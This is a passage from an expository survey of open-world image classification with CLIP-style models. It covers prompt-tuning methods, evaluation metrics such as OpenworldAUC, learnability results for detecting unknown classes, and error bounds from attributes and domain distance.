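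Step 2 measures certainty by entropy, $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same. If $H_b$ and $H_n$ are the average entropies of the pretend-base and pretend-new images, the loss is

$$L_{CE} + \max(0,\; 0.4 + H_b - H_n)$$

The second term disappears once the pretend-new images have an average entropy at least 0.4 higher. The method uses no images of real new classes, but it assumes that those classes will look unfamiliar in the same way as the held-out ones. Whether detection can be learned from base classes at all is a separate question.

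Zhou and colleagues compared the methods over five runs on the 11 datasets. In the table below, SHIP trains a generator of artificial image features, and the prompt ensemble is untuned CLIP with several hand-written prompts.

| Method | Harmonic mean, separate lists | Accuracy, joint list | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 70.84 | 63.92 | 80.67 |
| CLIP, prompt ensemble | 71.65 | 65.39 | 81.65 |
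| CoOp | 72.14 | 65.57 | 75.81 |
| SHIP | 72.26 | 64.51 | 80.71 |
| CoCoOp | 74.72 | 67.67 | 78.72 |
| DeCoOp | 76.13 | 69.69 | 91.57 |

DeCoOp has the best average on all three measures, but it improves detection much more than accuracy. Its AUROC is almost 11 points above CLIP's, yet its drop from the harmonic mean to joint accuracy is 6.4 points, only slightly smaller than CLIP's 6.9. One possible reason is that the threshold set using the pretend-new classes is wrong for the real ones. The detector could then make many mistakes despite a high AUROC, which depends only on how it ranks images.

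A much simpler method also comes close. Zhou and colleagues averaged the values of CoOp's tuned prompt with those of the original prompt and got 69.26% on the joint list without any detector. DeCoOp beats this by 0.43 points overall and 1.20 points on new classes, which is a small gain for a method that uses three detectors and three classifiers, at least if accuracy is the aim.

### Which score fits the mixed test?

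The usual harmonic mean does not measure confusion between the groups. Suppose a test has 100 base and 100 new images. Model A names 80 of each correctly when choosing from separate lists, and all 160 remain correct on the joint list. Its harmonic mean and joint accuracy are both 80%. Model B is the same except that a constant is added to all its base scores. This leaves the order within each group unchanged, so its harmonic mean is still 80%. If 60 of the 80 correctly named new images now receive a base name on the joint list, only 20 new images remain correct, and joint accuracy falls to (80 + 20) ÷ 200 = 50%.

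Zhou and colleagues got a similar result on the food photographs in Food101. SHIP and CoOp had nearly the same harmonic mean (86.84 and 86.65), but SHIP was 3.45 points less accurate on the joint list.

*OpenworldAUC* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out a different weakness of joint accuracy, which is that it changes with the proportions of base and new images. Model B is right on 80% of base images and 20% of new ones. With ten base images for every new one, its accuracy is 74.5%, and with the proportions reversed it is 25.5%. This dependence is reasonable if the developer knows what mixture to expect. Usually nobody does, and then the benchmark's mixture determines which method looks better.

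AUROC does not depend on the mix of base and new images, but it does not measure whether the model names the class correctly. A model that always detects the correct group and then picks a class name at random would have a perfect AUROC.

| Score | Measures detection | Measures naming | Independent of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, separate lists | No | Yes | Yes |
| Joint accuracy | Partly | Yes | No |
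| AUROC | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenworldAUC | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Adding AUROC to the harmonic mean would not solve the problem, because the sum takes no account of whether the two kinds of error fall on the same images. Hua and colleagues therefore count pairs. Draw one base image $x_b$ and one new image $x_n$ at random. The pair is a success if the base classifier names $x_b$ correctly, the new classifier names $x_n$ correctly, and the detector gives $x_b$ the higher base-group score $r$. OpenworldAUC is the probability of success:

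$$\Pr\big[\hat y_b = y_b,\;\; r(x_b) > r(x_n),\;\; \hat y_n = y_n\big]$$

Suppose there are two base images, one named correctly and one wrongly, and two new images, both named correctly. The base images have detector scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the new images have scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The table shows what happens when the two base images swap scores.

| | Correctly named base image scores 0.9, the other 0.4 | Correctly named base image scores 0.4, the other 0.9 |
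|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| New accuracy | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| Pairs in the right order (AUROC) | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Pairs in the right order with both names correct (OpenworldAUC) | 2/4 | 1/4 |

In the first case, the detector's only mistake is on an image that the classifier gets wrong anyway. In the second, the mistake is on an image that the classifier gets right, so OpenworldAUC is half as high, even though base accuracy, new accuracy and AUROC are the same in both cases.

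OpenworldAUC is closely related to the seen-unseen curve of 2016. Let $r$ be an image's highest base score minus its highest new score. With Chao and colleagues' constant $\gamma$, a base image gets its correct name on the joint list if the base classifier is right and $r(x_b) > \gamma$. A new image gets its correct name if the new classifier is right and $r(x_n) < \gamma$. The area under the curve traced by varying $\gamma$ over all values is the probability that both classifiers are right and $r(x_b) > r(x_n)$. This equals OpenworldAUC, provided both calculations weight the classes equally. Hua and colleagues extend the idea to systems with a separate detector.

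OpenworldAUC values look low compared with ordinary accuracies because three things must all go right. If a system independently succeeds at each one 80% of the time, it scores 0.8³, or 51.2%.

### A method that trains for pairs

Hua and colleagues also designed a tuning method for this score, Gated Mixture-of-Prompts or GMoP, and proved a generalisation bound for it. One prompt names base classes, another detects the group, and a fixed hand-written prompt names new classes as in untuned CLIP. The detector again learns from three splits of the base classes into pretend-base and pretend-new, with a separate prompt for each split. For a pair of training images, its loss is

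$$\varphi_b\,\varphi_n\,\big(1 - r(x_b) + r(x_n)\big)^2$$

The squared part is zero when the pretend-base image has a score of 1 and the pretend-new image a score of 0. The factors $\varphi_b$ and $\varphi_n$ are the gates, and each increases with the score the classifier gives to the image's correct name. Pairs that the classifiers are likely to name correctly therefore have more influence on the detector, because a pair with a wrong name is a failure whatever the detector does.

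Hua and colleagues reran the competing methods on the 11 datasets, with five runs each. The averages include DePT-Kg, a variant of KgCoOp from 2024:

| Method | OpenworldAUC (%) |
|---|---|
| CoOp | 47.59 |
| CLIP | 47.83 |
| MaPLe | 57.35 |
| PromptSRC | 58.21 |
| DeCoOp | 58.77 |
| DePT-Kg | 59.00 |
| GMoP | 60.94 |

CoOp again only matches untuned CLIP. GMoP leads the next-best method by 1.94 points on average and is best on eight datasets, though by 0.2 points or less on four of them. MaPLe beats GMoP on EuroSAT by 3.46 points. We would expect GMoP to have some advantage, since it is the only method here that trains directly for this score. PromptSRC comes within 0.56 points of DeCoOp without special training for detection, so methods that classify images well and stay close to CLIP already have much of the ability needed for the mixed test.

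On five datasets, Hua and colleagues also tested GMoP with five base images for every new one, then with five new images for every base one. Its score differed by less than 0.6 points between the two mixtures on each dataset, as expected of a measure that does not depend on the mixture.

OpenworldAUC does this by averaging over all thresholds, including many that no developer would choose. The developers of a working system have to choose one threshold before the system receives any new-class images, and a bad choice would lower the system's accuracy without changing its OpenworldAUC.

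## Can a model learn to detect images of unknown classes?

In the mixed test, every system had the names of the new classes. Without those names, the task becomes open-set recognition, where the base classes are known and everything else belongs to a single class, "unknown". DeCoOp's detectors learned a similar task from base classes that stood in for new ones. Theorists have asked when this kind of learning can be guaranteed to work.

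### Two kinds of error

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*, measure errors on known and unknown images separately. Let $h$ be a classifier with $C$ known classes and one extra output, $C+1$, for "unknown". Let $\ell$ be the loss, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The two partial risks are the average losses on each kind of image:

$$R_k(h) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\,\ell(h(x), y), \qquad R_u(h) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{unknown}}\,\ell(h(x), C+1)$$

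and their weighted sum is the α-risk:

$$R^\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_k(h) + \alpha\,R_u(h)$$

Suppose a classifier gets 10% of known images wrong and accepts 30% of unknown ones. Its α-risk is 20% with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 12% with $\alpha = 0.1$. If $\alpha$ is the share of unknown images in the test, the α-risk is the overall error rate.

Labelled images of the known classes give an estimate of $R_k$ but contain no information about $R_u$. A classifier that never rejects an image can have an $R_k$ near zero, but its $R_u$ is 1.

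### A guarantee from artificial unknowns

Fang and colleagues fill the gap with artificial examples:

1. Choose an auxiliary distribution $U$ that covers the input space, such as a uniform one, and draw random points from it.
2. At each point, estimate how dense the known images are relative to $U$.
3. Where this ratio is close to zero, label the point "unknown".
4. Train a classifier with $C+1$ outputs on the known images and the artificial unknowns together.

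Random points can work even if they don't resemble any real unknown class, under the strong condition that some classifier in the model's family perfectly separates known from unknown inputs over the whole input space. A model that learns to reject everything outside the region of known images will then also reject real unknown images, wherever they fall. $U$ has to cover the space because, in a region without auxiliary points, nothing in training would stop the model from assigning inputs to a known class.

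The resulting guarantee is a form of PAC learnability ("probably approximately correct"). With probability at least $1-\delta$, and given enough known images, the learned classifier $\hat h$ satisfies

$$R^\alpha(\hat h) \le \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R^\alpha(h) + \epsilon + \epsilon_0$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the family of classifiers that the model can represent. The guarantee is "agnostic" because it compares $\hat h$ with the best member of the family, which may itself make errors. It is only "almost" agnostic PAC learnability because of $\epsilon_0$, an error that more images do not remove, although a developer can make it as small as desired by changing the algorithm. It arises because the algorithm needs a cut-off for "close to zero", and some rare but genuine known images fall below it. The other error, $\epsilon$, shrinks at a rate close to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes about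 four times as many images. The number of images required may depend on the unknown distributions, so a developer cannot calculate it beforehand.

The theorem also needs a bounded input space and loss, continuous densities, a density ratio that its estimator can represent, and a model family of limited capacity. Without perfect separation, Fang and colleagues prove only a weaker bound. This bound includes the discrepancy between the artificial and real unknown images, which more known images cannot reduce.

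In experiments on handwritten digits, the method did best when the unknown images were random noise, with an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.953, against 0.859 for CGDL, a competing method. When the unknown images were letters from various alphabets, it scored 0.825, below CGDL's 0.850. This may be because random points are a better stand-in for noise than for real objects.

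### Why overlap defeats every learner

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues called the assumptions of the 2021 theorem, which came from a paper Fang also led, "very strong and unpractical". They looked for conditions that any learner would need, and found several situations in which no learner can succeed.

The simplest is overlap. Suppose each image has a single feature $x$. Known images spread evenly from 0 to 2, and unknown images from 1 to 3. A classifier should accept everything below 1 and reject everything above 2. Between 1 and 2 lies half of each group, and the right decision depends on the share $\alpha$ of unknown images:

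- Accepting the overlap costs $\alpha/2$, because the classifier then accepts half of the unknown images.
- Rejecting it costs $(1-\alpha)/2$, because the classifier then rejects half of the known ones.

The best rule accepts images in the overlap if 20% of all images are unknown, and rejects them if 80% are. The lowest possible error is 10% in both cases. But the learner trains only on known images, which look the same in both cases, so it cannot tell which rule to use. If its rule rejects a fraction $\rho$ of the overlap, its error exceeds the minimum by $0.3\rho$ in the first case and by $0.3(1-\rho)$ in the second. At least one of these excesses is always 15 percentage points or more, however many known images the learner has.

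Fang and colleagues turn this into a general test. Detection is learnable for every mixture only if

$$\min_h R^\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\min_h R_k(h) + \alpha \min_h R_u(h)$$

for all $\alpha$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1. In the example the right-hand side is zero, since accepting everything gives $R_k = 0$ and rejecting everything gives $R_u = 0$. The left-hand side is 10% at $\alpha = 0.2$, so the condition fails. It follows that no learner works for all possible distributions, unless the model family is so poor that it offers only one way to accept and reject. Knowing $\alpha$ would let a developer pick the right rule in the example, but the 10% error would remain.

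### When detection becomes learnable

Detection can be unlearnable even when known and unknown images don't overlap, because the two can still lie arbitrarily close together. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows this with a very simple family of rules, each of which accepts every point between 0 and 1 except one. If all unknown images fall on the missing point, no finite set of known images is enough to locate it. This disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper that such simple families would be learnable whenever a perfect rule exists. Garov and Chaudhuri also show that no learner can keep its expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for every pair of non-overlapping distributions. With equal numbers of known and unknown images, this bound is 25%.

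The analysis then adds conditions one at a time and distinguishes two kinds of success. In uniform learning, a fixed number of images of known classes is enough to reach the desired accuracy for every distribution that meets the conditions. In non-uniform learning, the learner eventually reaches that accuracy, but nobody can set a limit in advance on how many images it will need.

| Condition | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
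|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| A gap of more than a known distance $\tau$ | Possible | Possible if the known region has a bounded size |
| No overlap, and a smooth density for known or for unknown images | Possible | Possible if the known region has a bounded size |
| No overlap, and a convex known region | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
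| No overlap, a convex known region and a density for known images | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions |

The learner for the gap condition accepts every input within distance $\tau$ of a training image and rejects the rest. It never accepts an unknown image, because none can be that close, and it wrongly rejects fewer known images as the training images fill the known region. Suppose the known images lie between 0 and 10 and the gap is larger than 1. Divide the range into ten intervals of length 1. The learner accepts the whole of any interval that contains a training image, so it can wrongly reject known images only in the empty intervals. With 100 training images, those intervals contain at most 3.7% of known images on average. In $d$ dimensions the same argument needs at least $10^d$ cells, so it gives no useful bound for CLIP's 512-dimensional vectors unless the images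 occupy only a small part of the space.

Fang and colleagues' positive results have a similar problem. For ordinary fully connected networks and non-overlapping distributions, they prove that detection is learnable by a large enough network exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, but there are more than $10^{362{,}000}$ possible colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. A more practical result applies when there is a finite list of possible distributions of known images. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each distribution on the list, a single rule is nearly optimal both on the known images and on every kind of unknown image that might accompany them.

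We cannot confirm any of these conditions from images of known classes alone, because each condition partly concerns the unknown classes. The flower test is a hard case because known and unknown species can look very similar. Fang and colleagues warn that tasks of this kind may involve overlap and so may not be learnable.

### Setting a threshold with unlabelled images

A developer who also has unlabelled images from where the system will be used can get a guarantee without a gap or perfect separation. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, give the example of a survey of freshwater insects. The scientists have a set containing only known species and a new, unlabelled sample that includes some unknown species, and they can estimate the share $\alpha$ of insects in the new sample that belong to unknown species.

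An anomaly detector trained on the clean set gives every image a score, with higher scores for stranger images. Let $F_0(t)$, $F_m(t)$ and $F_a(t)$ be the shares of known, mixed and unknown images that score at most $t$. The mixed sample contains both groups, so

$$F_m(t) = (1-\alpha)F_0(t) + \alpha F_a(t), \qquad\text{hence}\qquad F_a(t) = \frac{F_m(t) - (1-\alpha)F_0(t)}{\alpha}$$

The developer can measure $F_0$ and $F_m$ and calculate $F_a$ without knowing which images are unknown. Suppose the mixture has 1,000 images and $\alpha = 0.2$, so about 800 are known and 200 unknown. If 90% of clean images score at most 0.6, about 720 of the 800 known images should also score at most 0.6. If 730 images in the mixture do, the other ten must be unknown, which is 5% of the 200 unknown images. The table repeats the calculation for two other thresholds.

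| Threshold | Known images at or below it | Mixed images at or below it | Estimated share of unknown images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 64.4% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 90% | 73.0% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 95% | 80.0% | 20% |

The algorithm selects the highest threshold that catches at least 95% of unknown images, which is 0.6. This threshold also wrongly flags 10% of known images as unknown.

With finite samples the estimate is uncertain. Let $q$ be the share of misses that the developer aims for and $\epsilon$ an allowance for sampling error. Liu and colleagues prove that the system detects at least $1-q-\epsilon$ of unknown images, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the clean and mixed sets each contain

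$$n > \frac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

images. For $q = \epsilon = \delta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, that is about 71,000 images per set. At $\alpha = 0.05$ it is 1.3 million, because a mixture with few unknown images reveals little about them. The formula is very cautious, though. In a simulation with $\alpha = 0.2$, a target of 98% and only 1,000 images per set, the method detected 97.2% of unknown examples on average.

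The guarantee still holds if the developer overestimates $\alpha$, provided unknown images tend to get higher scores than known ones. But overestimates lead to more false alarms. With 0.25 in place of the true 0.2, the estimated share of unknown images missed at a threshold of 0.6 rises from 5% to 22%. Bringing it back to 5% requires lowering the threshold until at least 75% of known images cause false alarms, even with a detector that separates the two groups perfectly. On six standard datasets, Liu and colleagues found that overestimating $\alpha$ by one percentage point or less raised the false-alarm rate by 1 to 34 points.

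The theorem is consistent with the impossibility results because it limits only the share of unknown images that are missed. In the overlap example, with $x$ itself as the score, catching 95% of unknown images means rejecting everything above 1.1, including 45% of the known images. The guarantee also requires future unknown images to come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample, so it does not cover an insect species that arrives later. A developer cannot obtain the guarantee before images of the new classes arrive, because the mixed sample must contain them.

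### What the names add

Giving a detector the name of a new class changes the comparison it has to make. Suppose CLIP receives a photograph of a flower whose name is not on its list, and the two listed names have similarities of 0.20 and 0.14 to the photograph. At CLIP's minimum temperature of 0.01, the first name gets a probability of 99.8%, although both names are wrong. If the developer adds the correct name and its similarity is 0.27, that name gets 99.9%. The system then only has to find the highest similarity, whereas without the correct name it has to judge whether 0.20 is low enough to reject both listed names.

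In the theory's terms, names narrow down the possible distributions of the new images. They help only as far as a name's vector indicates where the images of its class lie. Without some assumption of this kind, nobody can guarantee correct naming either. If two species look the same in photographs, their image distributions overlap whatever names are on the list.

### Incomplete lists of names

Real lists often lie between the two extremes. In object detection, where a model finds and labels each object in a picture, users may name only the objects they want. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Omission*, tested detectors on COCO, a dataset with 80 classes of everyday objects. When they shortened the list to eight classes, Grounding DINO-L's average precision on those eight fell by 16.2 points, to 55.8. The detector labelled an unlisted vase as a bowl, for example.

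Adding the names of other objects in the picture recovered 12.4 points, even though the detector could not give those names as answers. Adding as many names of absent objects helped little. Zhang and colleagues' method needs no human to supply the extra names. CLIP proposes eight names from a list of 1,203, a filter removes those too closely related to the user's classes, and the rest serve only as context. This recovered 79% of the loss.

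The result does not carry over directly to CLIP as a classifier. Grounding DINO mixes the text into its processing of the image, so an extra name can change how it represents an object. CLIP computes the image vector without the names, so an extra name can help only as a competing answer. Zhang and colleagues found that detectors with text-independent image features lost little when the list of names was shorter.

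*Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (Qin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when CLIP is tuned on unlabelled images of every class but some class names are withheld until the test. Existing methods usually tune CLIP on labels that it assigns to the images itself. When a class's name is missing, CLIP can only give its images a wrong label, and tuning reinforces the mistake. With 30% of the names missing, seven of nine existing methods were less accurate over all classes than untuned CLIP, which averaged 54.79% on eight datasets. The best of the nine reached 55.15%.

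Qin and colleagues' method reached 57.72%. It learns to turn image vectors into invented names, sorts the unlabelled images into twice as many clusters as there are real names, and tunes the prompt to separate both these clusters and the named classes. Its accuracy on the omitted classes is roughly the same as untuned CLIP's, so most of the gain seems to come from the named classes.

They also prove a bound on the mismatch between the real names of omitted classes and the nearest invented names:

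$$\text{mismatch} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\varepsilon_{\text{proj}} + b_o + r_o)^2$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{proj}}$ is the error in turning images of named classes into text vectors, $b_o$ measures how badly mixtures of named classes reproduce the omitted ones, and $r_o$ is the distance from the text vectors of omitted-class images to the nearest invented name. The mismatch is a difference between vectors, so a small value does not guarantee correct classification. A developer can't calculate $b_o$ during tuning because it depends on the missing names and on which images belong to them.

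## What must be assumed before new-class error can be bounded?

Any guarantee for new classes needs an assumption about how names or descriptions relate to images, and a simple argument shows why.

### The label-swap argument

Suppose a classifier tuned on 51 flower species must tell apart two new ones, "ladora" and "mirell", whose names give no clue to their appearance. In one possible world, ladoras are red and mirells are white. In another, the colours are swapped. The two species are equally common, and the base photographs and their labels are the same in both worlds.

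Training produces the same classifier in both worlds, because the data are the same. The classifier then gives each new photograph the same name in both, and every answer that is right in one world is wrong in the other. If its error rate is $e$ in the first world, it is $1-e$ in the second, and the average is

$$\frac{e + (1-e)}{2} = \frac12$$

A classifier that gets 10% of the new photographs wrong in one world gets 90% wrong in the other, where the two species' names are swapped. No error bound that holds in both worlds can be below 50%, the error rate of a coin toss. With 51 new species, shifting the list of names along by one species at a time gives 51 possible worlds. Each answer is right in exactly one of them, so accuracy averaged over all 51 is 1/51, or about 2%.

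Unlabelled photographs of the new flowers don't help either, since half show red flowers and half show white ones in both worlds. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves a general result of this kind. In its simplest example, training and test points alternate along a line. The training points are all labelled 0, and the test points are either all labelled 0 or all labelled 1. The learner receives the test points without labels, and whatever it predicts, its error rates in the two cases add up to one. So for any learner and any number of examples, some labelling of the test data gives an error of at least one half, with probability at least one half.

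This argument limits what anyone can prove, but a classifier can still do well on new classes. Untuned CLIP classifies most photographs of the new species in Flowers102 correctly. A proof, however, has to exclude one of the two worlds by an explicit assumption. If a ladora is described as having "red petals", for example, a proof can exclude the world with white ladoras by assuming that the description is accurate and that a detector trained on red base flowers also recognises red on new ones.

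### Attributes as an error-correcting code

The 2009 analysis by Palatucci and colleagues, which they believed gave the first formal guarantee for new classes, relies on attributes in this way but allows for some mistakes by the attribute detectors. Their example uses five yes-or-no questions about an animal: whether it has fur, has a tail, breathes under water, eats meat and moves slowly. A dog has the code (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). A sea urchin, if we count it as a plant-eater, has the code (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), which differs from the dog's in all five attributes.

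Suppose the detectors examine a photograph of a dog and miss both the fur and the tail. The predicted code is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), which differs from the dog's code in two places and from the sea urchin's in three, so the dog's code is still the nearest. A third mistake would make the sea urchin's code nearer. A shark, with the code (0, 1, 1, 1, 0), differs from a dog in only two attributes, so missing the fur alone produces a tie between them.

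If two classes differ in $d$ attributes and fewer than $d/2$ predictions are wrong, the predicted code is less than $d/2$ from the correct code and more than $d/2$ from the other, so choosing the nearer code gives the right class. Mistakes on attributes that the two classes share don't affect this choice, because they add equally to both distances.

Xu, Tsang and Liu (2019), in *Improving Generalization via Attribute Selection on Out-of-the-box Data*, turn this into a bound for any number of classes. Let $N$ be the number of attributes, $\tau$ the smallest distance between any two class codes, and $\bar B$ the average error rate of the attribute detectors. Each misclassified image has at least $\tau/2$ wrong attributes, and the average image has at most $N\bar B$, so

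$$\text{error rate} \le \frac{N\bar B}{\tau/2} = \frac{2N\bar B}{\tau}$$

With 85 attributes, a smallest distance of 20 and detectors that are wrong 5% of the time, an image has 4.25 wrong attributes on average and the bound is 42.5%. At a detector error of 12% the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. The bound is this high because it covers the worst case, in which the mistakes cluster in whatever way misclassifies the most images. If the mistakes were independent, only about 1% of images would have the ten or more wrong attributes that misclassification requires.

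### How many examples the detectors need

Palatucci and colleagues also calculate how much training data would be enough. They assume $p$ yes-or-no attributes, each with its own linear classifier, and proceed as follows:

1. Let $R(z)$ be the share of class codes within distance $z$ of the predicted code. The chance that at least one of $n$ randomly drawn codes is that close is $G(z) = 1-(1-R(z))^n$.
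2. Choose an acceptable risk $\gamma$ of such a coincidence, and find the largest number of wrong attributes $t$ for which $G(t) \le \gamma$.
3. Train every attribute classifier until its error rate is at most $t/p$. For images with $D$ numbers each, a standard result in learning theory says that this succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of examples $M$ satisfies

$$M \ge \frac{p}{t}\left[4\log\frac{2}{\delta} + 8(D+1)\log\frac{13p}{t}\right]$$

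4. Multiply three probabilities: that all the classifiers reach their target, that they make at most $t$ mistakes on the image, and that the nearest code is then the correct one:

$$(1-\delta)^p \cdot \Pr\big[\text{Binomial}(p,\, t/p) \le t\big] \cdot (1-\gamma)$$

With 20 attributes and ten classes whose codes are set by coin tosses, the risk of a coincidence is 1.3% at a distance of three and 5.8% at four, so $\gamma = 5\%$ allows three mistakes. Each detector may then be wrong 15% of the time. With $\delta = 1\%$, the three factors are 0.82, 0.65 and 0.95, and the guaranteed chance of naming a new-class image correctly is about 50%, compared with 10% for guessing. For CLIP's 512-number image vectors, the formula requires well over 100,000 examples.

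The middle factor is low because detectors that are wrong 15% of the time make three mistakes on average, which is already the maximum allowed. Its value also depends on assuming that mistakes are independent. With the same error rates, the share of images with at most three mistakes could range from 25% to 100%, depending on how the mistakes coincide.

The brain-scan experiment in the same paper does not test this bound. Its models learned from 58 averaged scans per person, each with 500 measurements. The formula would require more than 10,000 examples for inputs of that size, even if every attribute prediction were allowed to be wrong. The models were still right far more often than chance, so the method can work with far less data than the proof requires.

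### Do the detectors still work on new classes?

The learning theory in step 3 covers only images from the same distribution as the training images. Suppose the zebra is the only base class that is striped and the only one shaped like a horse. A detector that responds to horse shape would then label every base image correctly for "striped" but miss the stripes on a tiger, and more zebra photographs would not reveal the problem.

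Palatucci and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating the classes as a random sample. In *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes*, Mazzetto, Menghini and colleagues (2022) object that most experiments fix the base and new classes beforehand. They also question the assumptions that a program can learn each attribute independently and that all images of a class have the same attributes.

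Xu and colleagues' bound has the same gap. Their proof adds up attribute mistakes over new-class images, so $\bar B$ must be the detectors' error rate on those images, which a developer with only base images cannot measure. Because attributes chosen on base images may work poorly on new classes, they choose attributes on artificial images generated from the new classes' descriptions. But their proof that this choice lowers the bound assumes that the artificial images resemble the real ones.

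A bound can also improve without any new information. *Complementary Attributes* (Xu, Tsang and Liu, 2018) adds an opposite to every attribute, such as "not small" for "small", and derives a higher probability of success from Palatucci and colleagues' formula by treating the doubled list as independent attributes. But if each opposite only reverses the original yes-or-no prediction, all distances and all mistakes double and the nearest class stays the same. In experiments with graded attributes, adding opposites did raise accuracy, by an average of 2.95 points over five methods, but something other than the theorem must explain that gain.

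### What a table of attributes can guarantee

Mazzetto and colleagues separate the detectors' mistakes from the limits of the descriptions by assuming perfect detectors. They also assume a table that gives, for each new class, the share of its images with each attribute. This table does not show which attributes occur together, which can matter a great deal. Suppose two equally common classes each have attribute 1 in half of their images and attribute 2 in half. The following table gives two ways this could happen.

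| Attributes in the image | Case 1: class A | Case 1: class B | Case 2: class A | Case 2: class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Neither | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Only attribute 1 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only attribute 2 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In case 1, counting the attributes identifies the class every time. In case 2, the classes are indistinguishable and the error is 50%. The descriptions are the same in both cases, so they cannot guarantee an error below 50%.

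For two equally common classes, let $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ be the shares of images with attribute $i$. The lowest error that any method can guarantee is

$$Q = \tfrac12\left(1 - \max_i |\alpha_i - \beta_i|\right)$$

If 90% of the images of one class show a tail and 30% of the other's do, $Q$ is 20%. A rule that uses only the tail achieves this, misclassifying 10% of the first class and 30% of the second. Further attributes with smaller differences do not lower $Q$, because in the worst case they repeat what the tail already indicates. A classifier can still do better than $Q$ if the other attributes add information that the tail does not provide.

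A developer can calculate $Q$ before any new-class images arrive. If the detectors are perfect, $Q$ also gives an upper limit on the error. If they are imperfect, the developer must add their error on new images to that limit. If the tail detector is wrong on at most 10% of new images, the rule's total error is at most 30%, but that 10% is again an assumption about images the developer doesn't have.

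In experiments with up to 15 attributes, the errors of real zero-shot methods were often well above the calculated limit. Mazzetto and colleagues attribute most of the difference to attribute detectors that did not transfer to new classes. When they trained and tested the methods on artificial data from the worst-case distribution, the errors came close to the limit. The limit for each pair of classes also helped predict which classes a method would confuse. For more than two classes, the exact calculation becomes impractical as attributes are added. With ten classes and 85 attributes, it would have about $4 \times 10^{26}$ variables.

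### New combinations of known attributes

A stronger assumption about how attributes combine can determine what a new class looks like. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, use the example of Waterbirds, a dataset in which each image shows a landbird or a waterbird against a background of land or water. Training includes every combination except waterbirds on land. They assume that each attribute contributes its own term $E_i$ to the probability density of an image $x$:

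$$p(x \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z(z)}\exp\Big(-\sum_i E_i(x, z_i)\Big)$$

Here $z$ is the combination of attributes and $Z(z)$ makes the density integrate to one. Because the terms add, the missing combination follows from the other three:

$$\begin{aligned}\log p(x \mid \text{waterbird, land}) ={}& \log p(x \mid \text{waterbird, water}) + \log p(x \mid \text{landbird, land}) \\ &- \log p(x \mid \text{landbird, water}) + \text{constant}\end{aligned}$$

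Mahajan and colleagues prove that a model of this form that fits the known combinations perfectly is also correct for every combination that such sums can reach. They also prove that no method can go beyond those combinations without more assumptions. With ten kinds of bird and ten backgrounds, for example, 19 combinations can determine all 100 if they pair one bird with every background and one background with every bird.

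*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) shows that if image vectors are exact sums of concept vectors, two combinations per concept value are enough for perfect generalisation. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that models must have such a structure to generalise in this way, and reports strong evidence of it in CLIP and SigLIP.

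Before seeing any images of the new combinations, a developer can check which ones are reachable, but not whether the additive assumption holds for them. For example, a duck's feet are usually under water in photographs of swimming ducks and visible on land, so the duck's appearance depends on the combination of bird and background. Every attribute value must also occur in training, so the theorem covers a new pairing of a known bird and a known background, but not a new species with a feature that no base class has.

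### The distance between base and new data

Another approach uses no attributes and instead measures how far the new data are from the training data. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) study problems such as applying a spam filter to a new user's email. The labels "spam" and "not spam" stay the same, but the messages change.

Let $\varepsilon_B(h)$ and $\varepsilon_N(h)$ be the error rates of a yes-or-no classifier $h$ on the base and new data. For every classifier in a family $H$,

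$$\varepsilon_N(h) \le \varepsilon_B(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{H\Delta H} + \lambda$$

The divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$ compares how often two classifiers disagree on each kind of data. Its definition takes the worst pair in the family:

$$d_{H\Delta H} = 2\max_{h,h' \in H}\big|\Pr_B[h \ne h'] - \Pr_N[h \ne h']\big|$$

The last term is the best joint error, the lowest total that a single classifier can achieve on both:

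$$\lambda = \min_{h \in H}\big(\varepsilon_B(h) + \varepsilon_N(h)\big)$$

If a classifier has 5% error on base data, disagreement rates differ by at most 10 percentage points between base and new data, and the best joint error is 6%, then its error on new data is at most 21%.

The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the classifier with the lowest joint error. If $h$ is wrong on a new example, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new data exceeds their rate on base data by at most half the divergence. On base data, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Adding these amounts gives the bound.

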